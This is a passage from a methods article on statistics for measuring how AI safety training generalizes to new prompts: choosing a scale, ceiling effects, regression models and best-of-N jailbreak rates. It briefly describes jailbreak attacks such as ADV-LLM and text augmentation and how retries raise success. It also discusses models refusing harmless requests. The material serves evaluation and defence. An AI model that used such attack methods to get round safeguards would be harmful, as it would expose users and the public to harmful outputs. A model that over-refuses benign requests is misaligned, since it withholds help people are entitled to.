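The evaluator should choose a main scale before seeing the results and state the assumption behind it. Otherwise, A's developers could pick R afterwards and B's developers could pick E. Suppose the evaluator expects the new prompts to weaken every method's tendency to refuse by a similar amount, and so chooses log-odds. The report can then conclude that A is safer on both sets and that, under this assumption, B generalizes better. It should add that A appears slightly better on R, which would be the right scale if the new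 prompts removed the same share of every method's refusals. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) follows a related practice by correcting a family of primary tests for multiple testing and treating secondary analyses as exploratory.

### Matching the source rates

Comparing methods at the same source refusal rate can avoid the problem, because ranking them by held-out rate then gives the same order on every scale. A developer can often match the source rates by comparing checkpoints or varying the amount of safety training.

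In a constructed example, model B and an early checkpoint of model A both refuse 90 percent of source prompts. B refuses 84 percent of held-out prompts, while the checkpoint refuses only 78 percent. At this level of source refusal, B therefore generalizes better on any scale. The finished model A is still safer than B.

A drawback of using the early checkpoint is that nobody may intend to release it. It might also rely on crude cues, such as alarming words, that matter less later in training, so B's advantage at 90 percent might disappear at 99 percent. Reducing the number of safety examples has a similar drawback, since a method may need its full training set to work as intended. It also requires extra training runs. Plotting several checkpoints of each method shows whether one method is ahead at every source rate or the curves cross.

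Matching models by their refusal rates on the source prompts works poorly near the ceiling. Five failures in 1,000 prompts are compatible with true failure rates from 0.2 to 1.2 percent, so two models that both score 99.5 percent could have very different true failure rates. Even at 90 percent, an evaluator who searches many checkpoints for a match will tend to pick one whose score matches partly by luck. To avoid this, the evaluator can use half of the source prompts to choose the checkpoint and the other half to measure its refusal rate.

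### Harder source prompts

Another option is to use source prompts that are hard enough to keep scores below the ceiling. In the simulations in *Robustness of statistical methods*, a real difference between two groups shrank towards zero as scores approached a ceiling or floor. Its confidence interval also narrowed, so equivalence tests indicated that the groups were the same. A log-odds transformation did not solve the problem.

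Percentage points and log-odds nearly agree in the middle of the range. Between 30 and 70 percent refusal, a one-point change in the refusal rate changes the log-odds by at most 19 percent more at one rate than at another. Two losses can therefore rank differently on the two scales only if the larger, in percentage points, exceeds the smaller by no more than 19 percent. R and E can still disagree in this range.

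Removing easy prompts shows what a harder set can and can't do. Suppose both methods always withstand 500 of the 1,000 prompts in both versions, and the evaluator drops those prompts from both sets.

| Constructed example, after dropping 500 easy prompts | Source failure | Held-out failure | Points lost | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1% | 10% | 9 | 0.909 | 10 |
| Method B | 20% | 32% | 12 | 0.850 | 1.6 |

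The failure rates and the losses in percentage points double, which makes the difference in R easier to see. E stays the same, and R and E still rank the methods differently on generalization. The models haven't changed, so the new failure rates apply to a harder set of requests and would overstate the harm from the original set.

Using harder prompts can also make the source set partly held out, because a prompt with an elaborate disguise may no longer resemble the safety-training data. The held-out set needs to be made harder in the same way, for example by translating the same hard prompts. Choosing prompts that defeated an existing model would also introduce the selection bias of OpenAI's jailbreak set.

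Refusal rates on a source set can also be below the ceiling because some of its prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study. Models in that study answered 31 to 52 percent of them without any jailbreak. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. Refusing such prompts less often would not make a model less safe, so evaluators should look for difficult requests that are still clearly harmful.

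### A logistic regression with an interaction

With many prompts, models or repeated responses, an evaluator can analyse all the results together with a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of an outcome. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, demonstrate a version for AI benchmarks that includes the difficulty of each question. For methods A and B, the model would be

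log-odds of failure = b₀ + b₁M + b₂T + b₃MT + uᵢ

M is 0 for method A and 1 for method B, and T is 0 for the source set and 1 for the held-out set. The interaction, b₃, measures how much B's log-odds loss differs from A's. The random effect uᵢ represents the difficulty of prompt i and is the same for its source and held-out versions. The model assumes that these effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero.

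Leaving out the random effects for now, the counts for A and B give b₀ = −5.29, b₁ = 3.10, b₂ = 2.35 and b₃ = −1.81. To turn a sum of coefficients x back into a failure rate, we use

failure rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For A on source prompts, x is −5.29, which gives a failure rate of 0.5 percent. For B on held-out prompts, x is the sum of all four coefficients, about −1.66, which gives 16 percent. Without the interaction, B would lose as much in log-odds as A did, so x would be 0.15 and B would fail on 54 percent of held-out prompts.

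The interaction is 3.7 standard errors from zero, so the difference in log-odds losses is very unlikely to be due to chance. In percentage points, however, B lost 6 and A lost 4.5. This difference of 1.5 points is in the opposite direction and is not significant (interval −1.8 to 4.8). Both results are correct, because B's failure rate rose far less than A's log-odds loss would predict but only slightly more than A's 4.5-point loss would.

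*Consumer response to media information*, an economics study of reactions to news about grapefruit and medicines, cites work by Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd showing that the sign of an interaction coefficient need not match the sign of the interaction in probabilities. An increase of 1 in log-odds, for example, raises a failure rate of 50 percent by 23 points but a rate of 0.5 percent by only 0.8 points. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* treats this difference as an advantage, since an outcome that is already nearly certain has less room to change. Even so, the evaluator should convert log-odds predictions to failure rates before describing any effect on harm.

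### Averaging over prompts

Random effects complicate the conversion from log-odds to rates. Suppose a prompt of average difficulty has log-odds of failure of −5.29, and the random effects have a standard deviation of 2. Setting the random effect to zero gives a failure rate of 0.5 percent, but the average over all prompts is about 2.6 percent because a minority of hard prompts fail much more often. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* converts its coefficients at the reference level, with no random effect in the formula. This gives the rate for a typical item, but expected harm depends on the average rate.

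To predict average failure rates, the evaluator calculates the log-odds for each prompt under each method and version, including the prompt's random effect, converts them to probabilities and averages these across prompts. The evaluator then calculates the percentage-point losses, R and E from the four averages as usual. Repeating the calculation with plausible values of the coefficients gives intervals. If the report is about similar prompts in general, the evaluator should draw new random effects from the fitted distribution, and the intervals will be wider. *New Report*, the announcement by the US standards agency NIST of the work by Keller and colleagues, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on a wider population of similar questions.

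Evaluators can also account for repeated prompts without random effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses generalized estimating equations, which group the responses to each prompt and model average rates directly. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of refusals on biology research prompts, uses an ordinary logistic regression and adjusts the standard errors for the grouping. Both methods need fewer assumptions about how difficulty varies, but they do not estimate each prompt's difficulty.

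Zero counts are a problem in all of these models because no finite coefficient can represent a failure rate of zero. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of language models that use tools, the regression had to leave out three models that produced no harmful outcomes. The regression results therefore cover 174,928 observations from the 27 other models, but not the three models with the best records. For its claims about language, the paper instead relies on one paired difference per model, which remains defined when a rate is zero.

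A very large coefficient is another warning sign. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of false refusals, reports coefficients of −19.34 for two Qwen models compared with Llama 2 13B. Taken literally, their odds of refusal are about 250 million times lower than Llama's, a ratio far too extreme for any such test to establish. More likely, these models almost never refused. A Bayesian version of the regression can keep such models in the analysis, but its estimates for them will depend partly on the prior.

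### Removing saturated results

Some researchers check for ceiling effects by repeating an analysis without the highest scores. Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, a study that involved no safety training. They tested language models on school maths problems in 15 languages and fitted a logistic regression with random effects for problem templates, languages, models and model families. Models did better in languages with more text on the web, but this advantage was smaller for larger models (interaction coefficient −0.265).

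A ceiling could produce the same pattern. If large models already solve nearly every problem in English, making them larger can improve scores only in other languages. About a quarter of the 690 combinations of model and language had scores above 90 percent, so Enevoldsen and colleagues refitted the regression on subsets of the data.

| Results kept | Model versions | Scores above 90% | Interaction |
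|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 171 | −0.265 |
| Individual scores of 90% or less | 45 | 0 | −0.245 |
| Models below 95% in English | 29 | 12 | −0.205 |
| Models below 90% in English | 20 | 0 | −0.188 |

The interaction shrank by 29 percent under the strictest restriction on models but remained statistically significant. Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that the ceiling inflated their original estimate by roughly a quarter to a third, and that the rest of the effect is real.

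But removing results can introduce new biases. Enevoldsen and colleagues did not rely on the analysis that drops individual scores, because selecting observations by their own outcomes biases the estimate. A strong model's English result stays in the data only if the model happens to do badly on the test, so the remaining English scores are too low. Dropping whole models is better, but it changes which models the result describes. Only three of the remaining models had versions with and without reasoning, compared with 11 in the full data, so the smaller set could not show whether reasoning narrows the language gap.

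The restriction also kept large models only if they were unusually weak in English. In the published scores, the only remaining model with more than 22 billion parameters is Apertus-70B, which solved 22.7 percent of the English problems and an average of 58.5 percent in the other languages. Including a large model that does worse in English makes the language gap appear to shrink with size, which may explain some of the interaction that remained after the restriction. The check is good evidence that saturation did not create the whole effect, but weaker evidence of how much of the effect is real.

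The same check would be less useful for methods A and B, because dropping every refusal rate above 90 percent would remove both of A's results and neither of B's. In safety tests, the saturated results often come from the models that developers most want to understand.

### Choosing a measure for the decision

Someone choosing which model to release needs the held-out failure rates. For deciding where to spend money on further training, the percentage-point gap between the held-out and source failure rates may matter more, because closing that gap would prevent 45 failures per 1,000 held-out prompts for A and 60 for B.

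To predict results at a new source rate, researchers need a scale on which the effect stays constant. Suppose method A, applied to a different base model, fails on 2 percent of source prompts. If R stays the same, the new model will fail on 6.4 percent of held-out prompts. If E stays the same, it will fail on 20 percent, and if the log-odds loss stays the same, on 18 percent. The researchers can test these predictions against the new model's measured failure rate.

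If attackers can retry, the chance of at least one success matters more than the success rate per attempt. Assuming independent attempts and the same success rate on every prompt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts on the held-out set is 40 percent against A and 83 percent against B. B is more vulnerable even though its log-odds loss is smaller. On the source prompts, the chance against B is 65 percent, which is still higher than the chance against A on the held-out prompts.

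Real prompts differ in how likely they are to succeed. Suppose model A always fails on the same 50 held-out prompts and never on the others. Ten attempts then succeed on 5 percent of prompts, the same as one attempt. If repeated attempts on each prompt are independent, A's ten-attempt rate can be from 5 to 40 percent and B's from 16 to 83 percent. These ranges overlap, so A could be easier to break in ten attempts even though it fails less often on a single attempt. An attacker who learns from each refusal could exceed both upper limits.

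Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured this variation. They attacked two models with 159 harmful prompts, making 10,000 attempts per prompt for each combination of attack, model and judge. They assumed that each prompt has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. The success rate after N attempts is then

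1 − [β(β + 1) … (β + N − 1)] / [(α + β)(α + β + 1) … (α + β + N − 1)]

The table compares two of their attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM is a trained model that adds adversarial text to a prompt, while text augmentation randomly alters letters and capitalization. The 1,000-attempt rates are published measurements. The other columns are recalculated from the fitted values of α and β.

| Attack | One attempt | Ten attempts if all prompts were alike | Ten attempts, fitted | 1,000 attempts, measured |
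|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 27% | 96% | 49% | 75% |
| Text augmentation | 15% | 80% | 50% | 93% |

Treating all prompts as equally vulnerable greatly overestimates success after ten attempts. It also fails to predict that text augmentation, which does worse than ADV-LLM on the first attempt, overtakes it by the fifteenth. ADV-LLM's successes are more concentrated on a few vulnerable prompts, so retrying helps it less. The Beta distribution fitted adequately in nine of the 12 combinations Feng and colleagues tested, including these two. This distribution implies that every prompt eventually breaks, but they also describe an extension in which some never do.

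Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they changed the sampling settings of two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, which make responses more random. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts began rising at much lower temperatures, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

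Chouldechova and colleagues also criticize an earlier paper for comparing an 89 percent success rate for its own attack with 31 percent for a rival. The first figure came from choosing the best of 392 responses per prompt, and the second from a single response. In their own experiment, repeating the original harmful prompts 50 times at a high temperature succeeded on 83 percent of them. The best jailbreak in another study had scored 88 percent on the same model, though with a different judge.

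An evaluator concerned about retries should sample several responses to each prompt and report the one-attempt and many-attempt rates separately. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts in total, ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts gave the most precise estimate of α, which controls how quickly success grows with more attempts.

### Compliance with benign requests

A model that refuses everything has an R of 1 and no held-out failures. A paper that reports any retention figure therefore also needs to report the model's compliance rate on benign requests, which is the share of those requests that the model helps with.

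The benign prompts should go through the same shift as the harmful ones. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* provides a suitable design, with 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts, each in English and five Indian languages. If a model complied with 98 percent of benign prompts in English but only 60 percent in Kannada, a high refusal rate on harmful Kannada prompts could largely reflect a general tendency not to answer in Kannada.

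Evaluators also need to measure benign compliance separately for each model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* found that the model influenced false refusals most, while rewording the prompts had relatively little effect. If two methods differ in benign compliance, the developer can adjust the amount of safety training until their compliance rates match, then compare their held-out failures. Benign compliance is often close to its ceiling, so evaluators need to report counts and intervals for it too.
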